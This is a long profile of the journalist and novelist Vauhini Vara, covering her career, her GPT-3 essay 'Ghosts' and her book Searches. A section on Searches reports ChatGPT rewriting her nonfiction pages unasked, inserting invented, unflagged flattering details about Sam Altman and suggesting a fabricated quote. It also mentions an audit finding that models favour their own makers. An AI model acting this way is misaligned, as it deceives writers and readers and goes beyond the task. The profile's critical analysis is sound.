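# Vauhini Vara: technology journalist and novelist

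## How did Vara become both a technology reporter and a novelist?

Vauhini Vara is a Canadian and American writer who has reported on technology companies since 2004 and published fiction for most of that time. Her books are the novel *The Immortal King Rao* (2022), the story collection *This Is Salvaged* (2023) and *Searches* (2025), a nonfiction book about living with the products of large technology companies. Many readers discovered her through "Ghosts", a 2021 essay about her sister's death that she wrote partly with an AI program. Since 2025 she has written often about AI in classrooms, newspapers and fiction.

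Vara took up technology early, both as a reporter and as a novelist. She was writing about Facebook when nobody else at her newspaper was, she profiled Sam Altman five years before ChatGPT came out, and she had finished a novel about government by algorithm before most people had used a chatbot. Her criticism of technology companies draws on her experience of meeting the people who run them and explaining their businesses to the readers of a financial newspaper, though that doesn't make her right about AI.

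### Oracle, Facebook and the limits of reporting

According to her website, Vara was born in Saskatchewan to Indian immigrants, grew up there and in suburbs of Oklahoma City and Seattle, later lived in New York and San Francisco, and now lives in Colorado. At Stanford University she worked on the student newspaper and minored in creative writing. She told the journalist Julia Angwin (2022), in *Imagining a World Ruled by a Corporate Algorithm*, that fiction came first. She was writing stories before The Wall Street Journal hired her in 2004, straight out of college, and she kept writing them on the side.

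The Journal assigned her to cover Oracle, the business-software company that Larry Ellison ran. She told Hari Sreenivasan in *How Reporting on Mark Zuckerberg Inspired a New Novel* (2022) that she then became the paper's first Facebook reporter because no one else was covering the company. So she was meeting Ellison, who was already famous and very rich, in the same years as the young Mark Zuckerberg. She was surprised by how little freedom both men seemed to have. Investors and customers put pressure on them, and at times it looked to her as if they couldn't have behaved otherwise. Vara saw material for a character in this as well as for a business story. A novelist needs people who want things and face obstacles, and the popular picture of an all-powerful chief executive leaves out the obstacles.

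The beat also frustrated Vara. Facebook was growing faster than anything she had seen, and its users kept coming back in a way that seemed new. She could guess at what such a company might look like in ten or twenty years, but she told Angwin that an article making that guess "wouldn't have been responsible journalism". Her response, at 26, was to leave for graduate school. She has since relaxed this fairly strict news reporter's rule. In June 2025 she published an essay in The New York Times on how likely OpenAI was to turn to advertising, arguing from the history of earlier companies.

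Vara went to the Iowa Writers' Workshop in 2008, on a two-year leave of absence from the Journal, and wrote short stories that had nothing to do with Silicon Valley. She began the novel there in 2009. In 2010 she returned to the paper full-time and wrote fiction when she could. When Jared Jackson asked about her creative process for *The PEN Ten*, an interview series by the writers' organisation PEN America, Vara objected that the phrase made it sound methodical. On many weekend days she would wake up, eat a taco and write until night. She also went years at a time without touching the book.

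She left the Journal in 2013, after writing hundreds of stories, to become business editor of The New Yorker's website, where she launched and edited the business section. She later became a contributing writer, and by 2015 she had written more than 100 pieces for the site. That year she and her husband, the novelist Andrew Altschul, had a son, which ended her writing weekends. Around the same time she went freelance. Magazine work also took up a lot of time, but it left gaps of days or weeks between deadlines that she could spend on the novel.

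### Small groups, large companies

Columbia Journalism Review lists Vara as a staff writer at The California Sunday Magazine, and she has also written for Bloomberg Businessweek, Wired, The Atlantic, Fortune, Harper's and Fast Company. *Journalism*, a page on her website, lists her articles with their dates. In these articles, she seldom reports on a giant company directly and usually follows a handful of people whose lives or plans depend on one.

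For example, Vara's January 2016 cover story for Businessweek, "Coders Like Us", examined Silicon Valley's failure to hire more Black programmers through four computer-science students at Howard University, a historically Black university in Washington. Marketplace's *Silicon Valley still has a diversity problem* (2016), a radio item about the article, reported that Facebook, Google and Pinterest were visiting the campus by then and that one professor was leading the effort to get students hired. Fair360, which covers diversity in business, reported that 94 percent of Howard's undergraduates were Black and took the article as fresh evidence against companies that had repeatedly promised change.

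Howard was a well-chosen place to look because recruiters were already meeting Black engineering candidates there, so employers couldn't say they were unable to find any. If the students still didn't end up in Silicon Valley, the explanation had to lie somewhere between the campus visit and the job offer. A reporter can observe that process by following named students, while workforce percentages don't show it. The experience of four students can show how a candidate ends up without an offer, but not how often that happens across the industry.

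In a May 2016 profile for the technology magazine Backchannel, Vara wrote about an entrepreneur who said she could predict how a child's life would turn out. Vara checked the claims and found problems with some of them. Later that year she reported on a Microsoft programme for hiring neurodivergent coders.

In May 2022, Wired published Vara's investigation of Shein, an online clothing retailer founded in China. Vara told Matthew Gilbert, in *Seattle writer weaves tech family history and climate*, that Shein was then the third most valuable private company in the world, behind SpaceX and the owner of TikTok, yet she could still describe it on her website as a "mysterious giant". Her article traced the company's rise and then examined the harm behind its low prices. A writer for the North Carolina paper INDY Week summarized it by asking readers to imagine a mall that never closes, where thousands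 of new items arrive every day and everything is absurdly cheap, and then to consider who suffers for it. Vara had also written in Businessweek in October 2016 about how ever-cheaper clothes hurt factory workers. The Shein article came out one day after her novel, and she cited the timing to Gilbert as proof that she hadn't given up journalism for fiction.

### Altman, and some terms

By the mid-2010s, Vara was choosing assignments partly to research her novel. She told Jackson that she often looked for ones that would teach her something she needed for the book, as long as they were interesting in their own right. Two of these were about AI. In September 2017, California Sunday published her profile of Sam Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator and had helped found OpenAI, an AI laboratory that did not yet sell anything to the general public. He became OpenAI's chief executive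 in 2019. In June 2018, Fortune published her article on Element AI, a startup that was trying to reduce the biggest technology companies' dominance of AI.

So when OpenAI's programs began to write passable prose, Vara already knew who was behind them. The programs are language models, which engineers train on large amounts of text to predict which words come next. A program that can do this well can also write. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, continued whatever text a user typed and was not built as a chatbot. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, is a chatbot built on successors of GPT-3. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on chosen examples to change how it behaves or writes, for instance to make it more polite or teach it one author's style. Vara got access to the text-continuing GPT-3 in 2021 and wrote "Ghosts" with it.

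### *The Immortal King Rao*

The idea for the novel came from her father. On a train in Peru in January 2009, he teased her for writing only short stories. She joked that he should give her an idea, and he suggested some events from the coconut grove in Andhra Pradesh, in southern India, where he had grown up. She told this story in The Hindu's *‘King Rao is more than a mere representation’*. His family is Dalit, the group at the bottom of the Indian caste hierarchy, once called "untouchable". They had worked the grove as tenants for generations and became its owners in the twentieth century, when Dalits became able to own land. Vara combined the grove with a novel she was already considering, about a technology chief executive, and spent thirteen years on the book.

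The book has three strands. In the first, King Rao grows up in the 1950s in a large Dalit family of coconut farmers. In the second, he moves to the United States in the 1970s to study engineering and founds a computer company called Coconut with Margaret, a white American artist who becomes his wife. *A Puget Sound tech dystopia*, from the Seattle radio station KUOW, likens the company to Apple and Microsoft in its early decades and to Google, Amazon and Facebook later, when it depends on people's data. The third is set in the near future on and around Puget Sound, near Seattle. King's daughter Athena is in prison, accused of involvement in his death, and she tells his story and her own as a defence addressed to the world's citizens.

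By Athena's time those citizens are called Shareholders, and a Board of Corporations governs them. King promoted the arrangement as a cure for corrupt and biased politicians. Coconut's algorithm, the Algo, uses everyone's social profile to make the decisions that legislatures and courts used to make. People no longer belong to a single employer but sell their labour when they like, and the system pays them in Social Capital, a score that also governs how they may live. Vara told Sreenivasan that the pieces already existed, since criminal records and other data about behaviour can affect who is judged creditworthy or trustworthy, and she extended that principle to all of life.

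Athena, the novel's first-person narrator, can describe scenes from before her birth because her father implanted technology in her brain that connects her to the internet and to his memories. Vara has given two slightly different accounts of how she arrived at this device. She told Sreenivasan that she invented it in 2009 because she needed a way to know everything about a boy on a coconut grove without being inside his head. She told Jackson that for most of the thirteen years there was no Athena. The drafts had a voice that belonged to nobody, readers kept asking whether it was human, and she worked out who was speaking only in the final years. The second account is more detailed and seems closer to how novels get written, but both may be true if she invented the technology early and Athena later.

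Readers have tended to treat the book as a prophecy, and Vara has encouraged them a little. She told The Hindu that she had invented a Trump-like president and a device for connecting minds to the internet, and that as real ones arrived, she had to revise the book to make its world stranger. Other novelists were imagining similar devices. Mond (2022), in *Ian Mond Reviews The Immortal King Rao by Vauhini Vara*, counted it as the third novel he had read that year in which people plug their minds into the internet, after books by Adam Roberts and Jennifer Egan. He attributed the trend to writers' suspicion of Zuckerberg and Elon Musk.

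Her picture of corporate rule draws more on her own reporting, and nobody in it seizes power. She told Angwin that wealth and power have been gathering in fewer hands, that technology has sped this up, and that companies already hire lobbyists to write laws in their favour. If this continues, she reasoned, companies will stop needing the go-between. She told Sreenivasan that people might even be grateful, because a company that takes over a failing public service is at least providing one. The executives in this story believe they are doing good and do what shareholders want, while the shareholders don't feel answerable for what the companies do. Responsibility is spread among so many people that no one has enough of it to act on. The novel makes this arrangement a form of government by calling its citizens Shareholders.

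The step from lobbying to ruling is weak. Companies lobby because legislatures can still hurt them, so heavy spending on lobbyists could equally mean that the state is still worth influencing. A novelist doesn't have to justify that step, and Vara claims only that her world could plausibly follow if present trends continue. Her account of why people would put up with such a system is more persuasive. Those in power tell everyone that smart, hardworking people have nothing to fear, and most people go along because they believe that describes them. She shows this happening on the coconut grove as well as under the Algo.

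Some characters, the anarchist Exes, do refuse and live outside the system. They came out of Vara's reading of Pierre-Joseph Proudhon, Emma Goldman's autobiography and the *Zhuangzi*, a Daoist classic. Their lives are hard, and they support themselves partly by making drugs and doing sex work. Vara told Angwin that she identifies with them but also finds them "naive and doomed from the start". She compared their position with that of journalists, who expose facts without knowing whether anybody is listening.

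King's caste makes the book hard to read as a plain success story. Vara intentionally gave him little sense of caste injustice, while other members of his family have a strong one. He sees the oppression around him, but instead of trying to end it, he builds another hierarchy with himself at the top. Vara said in Literary Hub's *Vauhini Vara on Grounding Fiction with Cultural Touchstones* that a man like King wouldn't build a successful company and then suddenly come to understand systems of oppression. She told Sreenivasan that her father read the novel and was proud of it, partly because so many portrayals of Dalits come from people who aren't Dalit.

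Vara's journalism also shows in the novel, where short histories of subjects such as the Wright brothers and the first human tools interrupt the plot. She told The Hindu that these passages gave her a place for material she had found down "research rabbit holes". Readers with little patience for such digressions may enjoy the book less. Justin Taylor, in The New York Times, called it "a monumental achievement" and admired it for not offering consolation. Nina Allan, in The Guardian, liked its ambition but thought that Vara had taken on too many ideas at once and that this weakened the novel's identity. The Kirkus reviewer enjoyed the wordplay but found some of the minor characters stereotyped.

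*The Immortal King Rao* was a finalist for the 2023 Pulitzer Prize for Fiction. The Pulitzer Prizes' *The Immortal King Rao, by Vauhini Vara* (2023) describes it as a family saga told in a "vibrant and surprisingly humorous voice". Two other novels won that year, Barbara Kingsolver's *Demon Copperhead* and Hernan Diaz's *Trust*, as Publishers Weekly reported in *Demon Copperhead, Trust, His Name Is George Floyd* (2023). Vara's novel won the Atta Galatta–Bangalore Literature Festival Book Prize and the Times of India's AutHer Award. It is listed as a Colorado Book Award winner in the biography on her website, but as shortlisted on the site's page for *The Immortal King Rao*. In 2023 the studio Wiip acquired the rights for a television series.

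### *This Is Salvaged*

The story collection came out in September 2023, but Vara began writing stories for it before the novel. She was already working on some of them when her father teased her on the train. The stories are small in scale. NPR's Deepa Fernandes, in an introduction reprinted in Vara's *Selected Press*, described them as being about women and girls who often struggle to connect and communicate. In "I, Buffalo", which won an O. Henry Prize, a woman whose drinking has made a mess of her life tries to pass for a lovable aunt. In the title story, an artist sets out to build a life-size ark to the measurements in the Bible. Grief runs through the book, which is also frank about bodies, and High Country News titled its review "Grief, girls and the gross". The collection won the High Plains Book Award and the Kalinga Literary Festival Book Award, and was longlisted for the Story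 Prize.

Vara has also spent years working with other writers. She has edited for The New York Times Magazine and The Atlantic, and she taught at Colorado State University in 2023–24. She helped start Periplus, a collective that mentors writers of color, and directs a fellowship for incarcerated writers who are finishing nonfiction books. Six of the writers she has mentored at the Lighthouse Writers Workshop in Denver have published books with major publishers or have them forthcoming. According to her own list of journalism, she published nothing in 2024, and *Searches* came out in 2025.

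## How was "Ghosts" written with GPT-3, and what did Vara conclude from it?

In early 2021, people could still use GPT-3 only by invitation. Vara had looked up samples of its writing and liked the odd ones best. When the New York Times asked it to imitate the paper's Modern Love column, it wrote about a couple who go out for dinner, then drinks, then dinner again. Vara wrote in *Ghosts* that she had never read such an accurate Modern Love. She asked Altman, whom she had profiled in 2017, whether she could try the program, and soon received an invitation to a web app called the Playground. Users typed into a large box and pressed a button, and GPT-3 continued the text in a similar style.

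Vara first tried using GPT-3 for fiction, but its responses left her uninspired, according to Wiener's 2025 New Yorker review of *Searches*. She stayed interested because the program had words to offer when she had run out. She said in a 2023 lecture that it seemed able to "unstick" her (Northup, 2023, *After working, writing with AI, Vara concludes only humans are human*). She also felt that she was doing something illicit. She and her husband both make their living by writing, so a machine that could do their work cheaply looked like a threat, and he muttered when she brought the laptop to bed.

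One night, Vara tried using GPT-3 to write a true story about her older sister, who had died of cancer in 2001, when both were in college. She had avoided writing about the death ever since. Vara told This American Life, a public-radio programme that later adapted the essay, that ideally GPT-3 would read her mind and write the rest for her.

### Nine versions

Vara typed a sentence and let GPT-3 finish the story. Then she deleted the machine's text, added more of her own and had GPT-3 finish the story again. The essay prints nine rounds, with her words in bold and GPT-3's in ordinary type, and the bold part grows with each version. She and her editor added some paragraph breaks to the machine's text and shortened a few of the stories, but otherwise left GPT-3's writing unchanged, including its errors. She doesn't say whether she kept GPT-3's first attempt each time or chose among several.

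Her first prompt was one sentence about her sister's diagnosis with Ewing sarcoma, a type of cancer, when the two were in high school. GPT-3 continued with a chatty story about sisters who play lacrosse, in which the sick one recovers, rejoins the team and is "doing great now". In Literary Hub's *Chatbot vs. Writer*, a podcast interview from soon after ChatGPT's release, Vara said the story was very hard to read. She reacted more as a person than as a writer, and felt she had to tell the program more.

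So Vara added that her sister had died four years later, and that she had thought she would die of grief herself. GPT-3 made the narrator a doctor and then a charity runner who hasn't missed a day since high school, though Vara has never been a runner. At the end of the second version, the narrator, who crossed America on foot in 1978, before Vara was born, is sitting on a wall in New York while a big man with a six-pack makes a rude remark.

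For the third version, Vara described going back to Stanford and feeling like a ghost. GPT-3 stayed on that subject for a few lines, one of which, "I was practicing my grief", felt true to her. Then a creative writing professor sits next to the crying narrator and says he is in love with her. For the fourth version, Vara added only a sentence about seeing her sister in dreams. In GPT-3's continuation, a therapist wants the narrator to feel better, but she would rather feel the loss. The story then digresses into a flatmate's wedding and the history of a ring.

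The fifth was more of a test. Vara wrote that she ought to conjure her sister for the reader but could remember only the same few details, which she left blank. GPT-3 filled in dark eyes and long, thin fingers. Her sister had both, which Vara told This American Life she found weird. But GPT-3's next line called these details "universal to all sisters", which explains the match well enough.

Vara then added real details about her sister: a loud laugh, a bossy manner, a broad nose, curly hair that fell out. She described helping her sister walk up from Clarke Beach, near their home, where her sister wanted the family to spread her ashes. GPT-3's sixth continuation is quieter and more domestic, with a burned pot of spaghetti and a passage about the ghosts of living people who have lost their sense of themselves. For the seventh, Vara added a childhood game of holding one's breath while driving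 past a cemetery, which her sister refused to play once she was ill. GPT-3 wrote about the sisters driving home from Clarke Beach. At a red light, the sister takes the narrator's hand, "the hand I write with, the hand I am writing this with".

The eighth prompt was the longest yet, nearly 600 words, and ended with the day the sisters' mother said she was moving out and each girl had to choose a parent. GPT-3 produced a long list of everything the narrator has lost, followed by a sentence about a ghost hurtling through the universe in a spaceship, which repeats until the text breaks off. In the ninth, Vara wrote about a tape of advice her sister had left her and things her sister had taught her, such as how to swim and how to insult racists back. GPT-3 added three short sentences, the last of which is "Once upon a time, she taught me to exist."

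In the first version, Vara wrote 24 words and GPT-3 wrote a little over 200. In the ninth, she wrote about 900 and GPT-3 wrote 15. GPT-3's text improved in between, which Vara explained by writing, "Candor, apparently, begat candor." This fits how a language model works. A single sentence about a teenager with cancer could begin almost any story, including many cheerful ones, while several hundred words in one person's voice leave fewer likely continuations. But the improvement was uneven. The prompt for the spaceship passage was longer and franker than the one for the passage about the held hand, and even the good passages matched Vara's tone better than they matched the events of her life.

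### Readers, a radio version and a play

"Ghosts" came out on 9 August 2021, according to The Believer's *Vauhini Vara* page. In *Why Vauhini Vara Used ChatGPT to Write a Book About Big Tech*, Khosla called it the first AI essay to go viral. Some readers wrote to Vara that they had never seen grief expressed better, and others looked forward to writers routinely working with AI. The novelist Alexander Chee selected the essay for *The Best American Essays 2022*. In This American Life's broadcast version, Vara explained what she had been thinking at each step and said her contest with the program had felt like a friendly duel. She also turned the essay into a play, which she describes in *Ghost Variations* as a series of vignettes in which a writer called Vauhini starts an experiment with an AI program out of guilty curiosity. The Denver Center for the Performing Arts chose the play for its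 2024 Colorado New Play Summit.

The enthusiasm worried Vara, who told the Chautauqua audience that she began to fear people would see her as "some kind of evangelist for AI literature". She had tried to prevent this. According to De-Canon's *Artist Profile*, she decided early on that anything she published with AI's help would have to be partly about what it means for AI to write, and about the emotions that companies might play on to sell it.

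In August 2024, a member of OpenAI's community team wrote to Vara that "Ghosts" had moved him and could inspire other writers to use ChatGPT as a creative collaborator. Vara describes the message in "The Intractable Courtship Between AI Language Models and Writers," an excerpt from *Searches*. In 2023, she had told the Chautauqua audience that GPT-3's closing sentences sounded nothing like a human and that she had kept them as a joke. By the time she reprinted the essay in *Searches*, she had replaced them with her own.

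### What she argued in 2023

In September 2023 Wired published "Confessions of a Viral AI Writer", Vara's essay about what the experiment had taught her. In the passage quoted in Longreads' *Confessions of a Viral AI Writer* (2023), she conceded that GPT-3 had written the best lines in "Ghosts", and she gave the held hand as her example. "Ghosts" was about two selves she couldn't reconcile, the one who had a sister and the one left behind, and the hand belongs to both. She had often heard that a machine could never write like a human because it has no body, but GPT-3's sentence about having a body moved her.

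The scene never happened, though. Vara writes in the *Searches* excerpt that she remembers nothing like it and can hardly imagine it, because she and her sister weren't sentimental with each other. She suspects she liked it so much for that reason, as a kind of wish fulfilment. Each time GPT-3 got her life wrong, she deleted the falsehoods and wrote something truer, and in doing so came to assert her own view of what had happened.

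Her later experiments went worse. ChatGPT gave her familiar plots in familiar language, and when she pointed out the clichés, it replaced them with others. She also tried Sudowrite, a startup's product that used AI models, including the one behind ChatGPT, to generate fiction. She gave it the premise of her story "I, Buffalo", whose alcoholic heroine has vomited somewhere in her house and can't remember where. Vara had written this as dark comedy, but in Sudowrite's version the woman resolves to clean up her act and make things right.

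Sil Hamilton, an AI researcher at McGill University, gave her a likely reason. OpenAI had fine-tuned ChatGPT to follow instructions, and he thought the company wanted it to sound "very corporate, very safe". Joanne Jang, who managed model behaviour at OpenAI, agreed that a good chatbot's job was to follow instructions but dismissed the idea that this had spoiled ChatGPT's prose. Vara later told The Nod (2025) that there was also a commercial reason, since literature is a small market and companies have more to gain from tools that write consistently.

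Vara's conclusions rest on a definition of writing. In a passage quoted in Nieman Lab's *What We're Reading* (2023), she draws on the novelist Zadie Smith, who has described style as the expression of a particular consciousness, and says she writes to get clearer about how the world looks from her own position in it. A language model imitates billions of words by other people and has no such position. The *Searches* excerpt defines writing slightly differently, as an attempt to put the world into language that doesn't exist until the attempt begins. This makes a stronger case against having a machine do the writing, because a writer who lets it find the words misses the chance to find out what she thinks.

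As a result, Vara never uses AI to produce prose she calls her own, she told the novelist Lincoln Michel in a 2025 interview for Counter Craft's *Processing*. She does use ChatGPT as she would Google, to look something up or find a word on the tip of her tongue.

### How well the argument holds

The complaint about clichés was fair for the products available in 2023, but Vara has since written about research in which thoughtful readers couldn't tell AI text from human fiction. She also didn't think bland prose was inevitable, and told Michel that GPT-3's livelier output made her fairly confident that someone could build a more interesting model.

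Her tests also did not isolate fine-tuning as the cause. By the later versions of "Ghosts" she was giving GPT-3 several hundred words of finished, intimate prose to continue, whereas she gave Sudowrite the premise of a story. When GPT-3 had only one sentence to continue, it too produced a cheerful recovery. Hamilton may well have been right, but the prompts differed as well as the models, and a fairer test would have given both programs the same text.

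The point about truth is stronger for memoir than for fiction. An essayist writing about her real sister can't include a tender moment that never happened without saying so, whereas novelists routinely invent such moments. If Vara had been writing a story about two fictional sisters, the held hand would have been as true as anything else in it, and she would have needed another reason to leave it out.

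Her other reason is that machine text has no one behind it. In the *Searches* excerpt, she calls language models parrots and says any significance readers find in their output is a mirage. She was thinking of "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their co-authors. She told Michel that a human speaker has a point of view and an idea of the person listening, while a model has neither and only produces language that looks the same.

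This seems too strong for the line she admired most. The beach, the drive, a hand on her sister's back and a narrator who is a writer were all in the text she had typed. GPT-3 put them together, and she recognised that the result expressed something about her grief and printed it. A person with a point of view had therefore endorsed the line, even if she hadn't composed it. Vara accepts something like this elsewhere. When her father sent her a haiku about mangoes that ChatGPT had written for him, she tried to judge whether it was any good, then decided that her opinion didn't matter because it was his poem.

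Vara joined an online group for Sudowrite users, where she met people who wanted something different from writing. Many published authors had scorned Sudowrite's novel generator. The users, mostly hobbyists and fan-fiction writers, thought the scorn was snobbish and perhaps unfair to disabled people. One mother was using the program to make up an adventure for her son because she didn't like what the bookshops had. Vara concluded that such tools may appeal more to people who think of themselves mainly as readers. This generous reading limits her definition of writing, which explains why she herself writes but doesn't give the mother a reason to stop using the program.

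Vara concedes that "Ghosts" counts against the claim that using a model bypasses thought, because the model made her think harder. She told Michel that one could easily argue GPT-3 had helped her write better, but she doubted that it would have done so twenty years earlier, when she was starting out. She cited research from Cornell in which people wrote about whether social media is good or bad for us, some with help from models fine-tuned to favour one side. Those people were twice as likely to end up on that side. Practised writers may resist such influence better, as she suggests, but her own case is weak evidence for it, because she was the only judge of how far GPT-3 had influenced her, and by her own account its best line appealed to her because it was what she wished had happened.

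Critics have disagreed about how much GPT-3 contributes to the essay. In Alta, the law professor G. S. Hans wrote that its banal inventions still graze emotional truths. VanDyke (2024), in *Rise of the Ghost Machines*, thought that the program never came close to what Vara felt and that the two voices don't really mesh. Personal Anthology's *‘Ghosts’ by Vauhini Vara* argues that the machine's prose isn't good in any conventional sense and that the interest lies in watching Vara move towards healing. If so, the device could seem like a gimmick, because the ninth version is almost entirely hers and would work alone as a short personal essay. Vara answers that she can't separate what she is trying to express from how she goes about it. The essay supports her answer, because the ninth version alone would be a moving account of a death but wouldn't show readers how long she took to be able to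 write it, or how many easier stories she turned down.

In *Error Message*, a 2026 essay on early AI fiction, Chandler Klang Smith admires that structure and thinks it belongs to its time. Smith thinks Vara knew that GPT-3 would get things wrong and set it up to do so. Vara's own accounts suggest that she was more hopeful, at least on the first night. But Smith is right that the structure belongs to its time. Current models can search the internet and read uploaded documents, so one of them could now get the facts of Vara's sister's death right, which would leave Vara much less to correct.

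Even with that change, she would still refuse to use such a text, because accuracy was never her only reason. On the podcast The One You Feed, she said that communicating gratifies her because she has made the effort herself, and that it does nothing for her if a machine does it. She told Michel it was still an open question whether readers also lose something when a beautiful line about someone's grief turns out to be false.

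## What does Vara say technology companies do to language and the self?

*Searches* (Pantheon, April 2025) argues that people go online to understand things and feel close to others, and that the companies meeting those wants also exploit them. Vara usually calls these companies Big Tech, meaning Google, Amazon, Meta and, in her later work, OpenAI. The companies collect what people write, and people keep writing because they get something useful back. In a Guardian essay about the book, *ChatGPT may be polite, but it’s not cooperating with you* (2025), Vara calls users "both victims and beneficiaries", which she thinks makes them complicit in the companies' power.

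The first chapter, which her publisher posted as *An excerpt from Vauhini Vara’s Searches* (2025), shows that this starts with willing use. At eleven or twelve, when she was unpopular at a new school in Oklahoma, Vara discovered America Online's chat rooms and was enchanted. A few years later she was asking Yahoo about her skin because she couldn't bear to ask a person. When her sister fell ill, she searched for the name of the cancer and the word "prognosis".

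Vara began the book nostalgic for that early internet, but she told Counter Craft that her reporting changed her mind. America Online had spent hundreds of millions of dollars mailing disks to people's homes, which led families like hers to sign up. Companies had made money from people's curiosity from the start, though this was harder to see then.

### A book made from her own data

Vara originally sold *Searches* as eight or ten experimental essays, most of them built from what she had typed into technology companies' products or got back from them. Her editor, Lisa Lucas, thought readers might miss the point, so Vara drafted a second set of chapters in about a month. These tell the companies' history alongside her own and now alternate with the experiments. Lucas also wondered what would happen if Vara gave the book to ChatGPT. Vara told Khosla that she first reacted with "horror and disgust",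 then decided doing so would be the most extreme form of the complicity she was writing about.

The title essay, which first ran in The New York Times in 2019, consists entirely of Vara's Google searches. Google has kept a record of them since 2005, and she has never turned the tracking off. She selected a decade's worth of questions beginning with words like "what" and "when". They include what truth is, what flower girls throw and when estimated tax is due. Open Magazine's *A Journalist Reveals the Power and Danger of Technology* singles out "what to send when a child dies".

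Reviewers drew nearly opposite lessons from the list. Jain, in the Washington Monthly review *How the Digital Age Changed Us*, thought such passages were the best in the book because they let readers feel the violation instead of hearing about it. Lalami (2025), in the Nation review *Search History*, found the list strangely comforting. She reasoned that Google may hold every search, but Vara selected and ordered these, so readers see only the version of herself she wants to show.

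Lalami makes a good point, which limits what the chapter can prove about the self. Vara's position falls between the two. In a 2025 interview with PEN America, she called the archive incredible but limited, since it keeps only the parts of her past that have monetary value for the company. She added that companies value her selfhood only as far as they can make money from it, and that by this measure ChatGPT has "a great sense" of it. This seems generous to ChatGPT, since in the book it gave her false information when she asked it who she was.

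The Amazon chapter is funnier and makes the argument better. Vara's friend Sanam Emami, an artist, boycotts Amazon because of how it treats workers. Vara agreed with Emami's reasons but kept shopping there. To make buying more of a nuisance, she resolved to write a long review of everything she ordered, and the chapter prints five months of these reviews. Writing them didn't make it easier for her to quit. It was also unpaid work for Amazon, which can use customers' reviews to produce AI-written summaries, as Vara notes elsewhere in *Searches*.

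Vara uses other products in other chapters. One is a mock presentation to investors, illustrated with AI-generated images. When she asked Microsoft's image generator for engineers and space explorers, it drew only men. Another chapter, about a year she spent in Madrid, appears in Spanish and English side by side. She discloses only in a note at the back that she wrote the Spanish and Google Translate produced the English.

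The clearest example of what these products do to language comes from Vara's father. He used ChatGPT to edit an email to her, and it changed the opening of "Then only you can produce great work" to "Only then can you". His phrasing was standard Indian English and sounded like him, while the correction was American. One such change does no harm, but Vara worries about the same edit being made in millions of emails by people who assume ChatGPT's wording is better.

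Vara also examines how technology companies acquire other people's language. In May 2024 News Corp, which owns The Wall Street Journal, agreed to let OpenAI use its journalism, in a deal that could be worth $250 million over five years. Vara had published more than 500 articles in the Journal, so she asked the reporters' union what rights she had over them. The union's director replied that new employees sign over all rights to their work, and that she had probably done so too. This is a more ordinary kind of taking than the word "exploitation" suggests, since she sold the articles to an employer under a contract written before anyone knew that a machine might learn from them.

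Vara dropped a planned essay made of other people's tweets because using their words without permission would have repeated what she accuses technology companies of doing. The book ends instead with a survey in which women answer questions about their memories, their families and what it is like to be alive now. She told Counter Craft that she loves this chapter and can say so because she didn't write it. She argued that a language model imitates an average person and so sounds like nobody, while these women told her things she could never have made up.

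### ChatGPT rewrites Sam Altman

After finishing the chapters, Vara pasted them into ChatGPT two at a time and played a timid author who wanted advice. She told Write or Die magazine that she thought of the conversations as a "power game" in which she and the chatbot were manipulating each other.

ChatGPT started with compliments and summaries. Lalami describes how easily Vara could steer it. When Vara said it would probably still find her portrayal of the big companies more negative than positive, it agreed and listed the exploitative practices she had covered. When she asked how to balance the portrayal, it listed technology's benefits to humanity.

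ChatGPT also rewrote her pages about Altman, which she says she never asked it to do. The new versions called him "a visionary and a pragmatist" and added invented details to what was supposed to be nonfiction, without flagging them. By the end of the conversation, ChatGPT was proposing that the book close with Altman telling Vara something he never said to her, that AI offers new ways to explore our humanity and that we must use it wisely.

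The exchange shows that ChatGPT could add false and flattering material about Altman, its maker's chief executive, to a writer's work. Vara noticed because she had profiled him and knew what she had written, but a writer with less experience or a tighter deadline might not have.

Vara's exchange with ChatGPT can't show that anyone at OpenAI wanted it to flatter Altman. ChatGPT may have picked up its tone from the many admiring articles about him in its training data, or it may have tailored its answers to Vara, who had brought up balance. Vara told Khosla that she thinks companies designed their chatbots to be generally cheerful, much as her bosses in customer-service jobs had told her to stay positive, and a chatbot like that might have flattered any chief executive. To separate these explanations, someone would need to run the same chapters many times, with neutral questions, with other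 companies' chatbots and with Altman's name swapped for a rival's. Vara wrote in The Guardian that she knew of no research on whether ChatGPT favours OpenAI, that she could only guess at the cause and that her own leading questions had probably played a part.

She also asked ChatGPT about its rhetoric. It answered that its way of communicating was "designed to foster trust and confidence" and could mislead. This answer is weak evidence, because a language model produces a likely answer to a question and has no first-hand knowledge of how people decided it should sound. OpenAI's own statements are better evidence. Vara quotes the company as wanting its products to "sound like a colleague". She also quotes a blog post that OpenAI wrote after withdrawing an update that had made ChatGPT too flattering. In it, the company said that ChatGPT's default personality "deeply affects the way you experience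 and trust it". So OpenAI thinks about trust when it designs the chatbot's manner. It also says that its products shouldn't try to influence what users think.

Some of the missing research may now exist. *Can frontier AI be impartial about itself?* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), an evidence review written by ChatGPT, reports an audit in which models from four of seven companies described controversies about their own makers more favourably than comparable ones about other firms. A chatbot's summary is an especially poor source on this subject, but if the audit holds up, Vara's suspicion was reasonable. Even then, the slant could come from training data rather than an instruction.

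Her larger argument doesn't depend on anyone's bad intentions. She told Khosla that executives who talk about "democratizing" an industry mostly mean it, even though such talk also serves them, and that she doesn't imagine a cabal choosing the word in a back room.

After the book came out, headlines said that Vara had written it with ChatGPT's help. One that she quotes in The Guardian is nearly identical to the line above Wiener's New Yorker review. Vara had meant to criticise the chatbot, so she searched the book for words like "collaboration" and found 30 uses. ChatGPT had written 25 of them, and the other five were in quotations, were ironic, or weren't about AI. A month after publication, she admitted that by printing so much of ChatGPT's language she might have helped to spread it. This is better evidence for her thesis than the Altman passage, because professional readers repeated the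 way of talking she had set out to expose.

### Advertising

In the Guardian essay, Vara pointed out that OpenAI's investors want a return, and that people will use a product more if they see it as a trustworthy collaborator. In June 2025 she wrote in The New York Times about where that return might come from. The Catalan newspaper Ara republished the Times essay as *The danger of advertising in ChatGPT* (2025).

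Her first example was Google, whose founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, wrote in 1998 that advertising made search engines worse for users. They then took investors' money, and after the dot-com bust they hired an executive to build an advertising business. When Google was going public, they told shareholders that ads made it more useful. Facebook followed a similar course, and in 2007 Vara broke the news that it would use data about users and their friends to target ads. Altman, too, had said he hated ads. But OpenAI was removing the cap on its investors' returns, and its finance chief said this brought it closer to a possible stock-market listing. Its executives had also begun to mention advertising as an option. Vara expected that if OpenAI gave in and sold ads, everyone else would follow.

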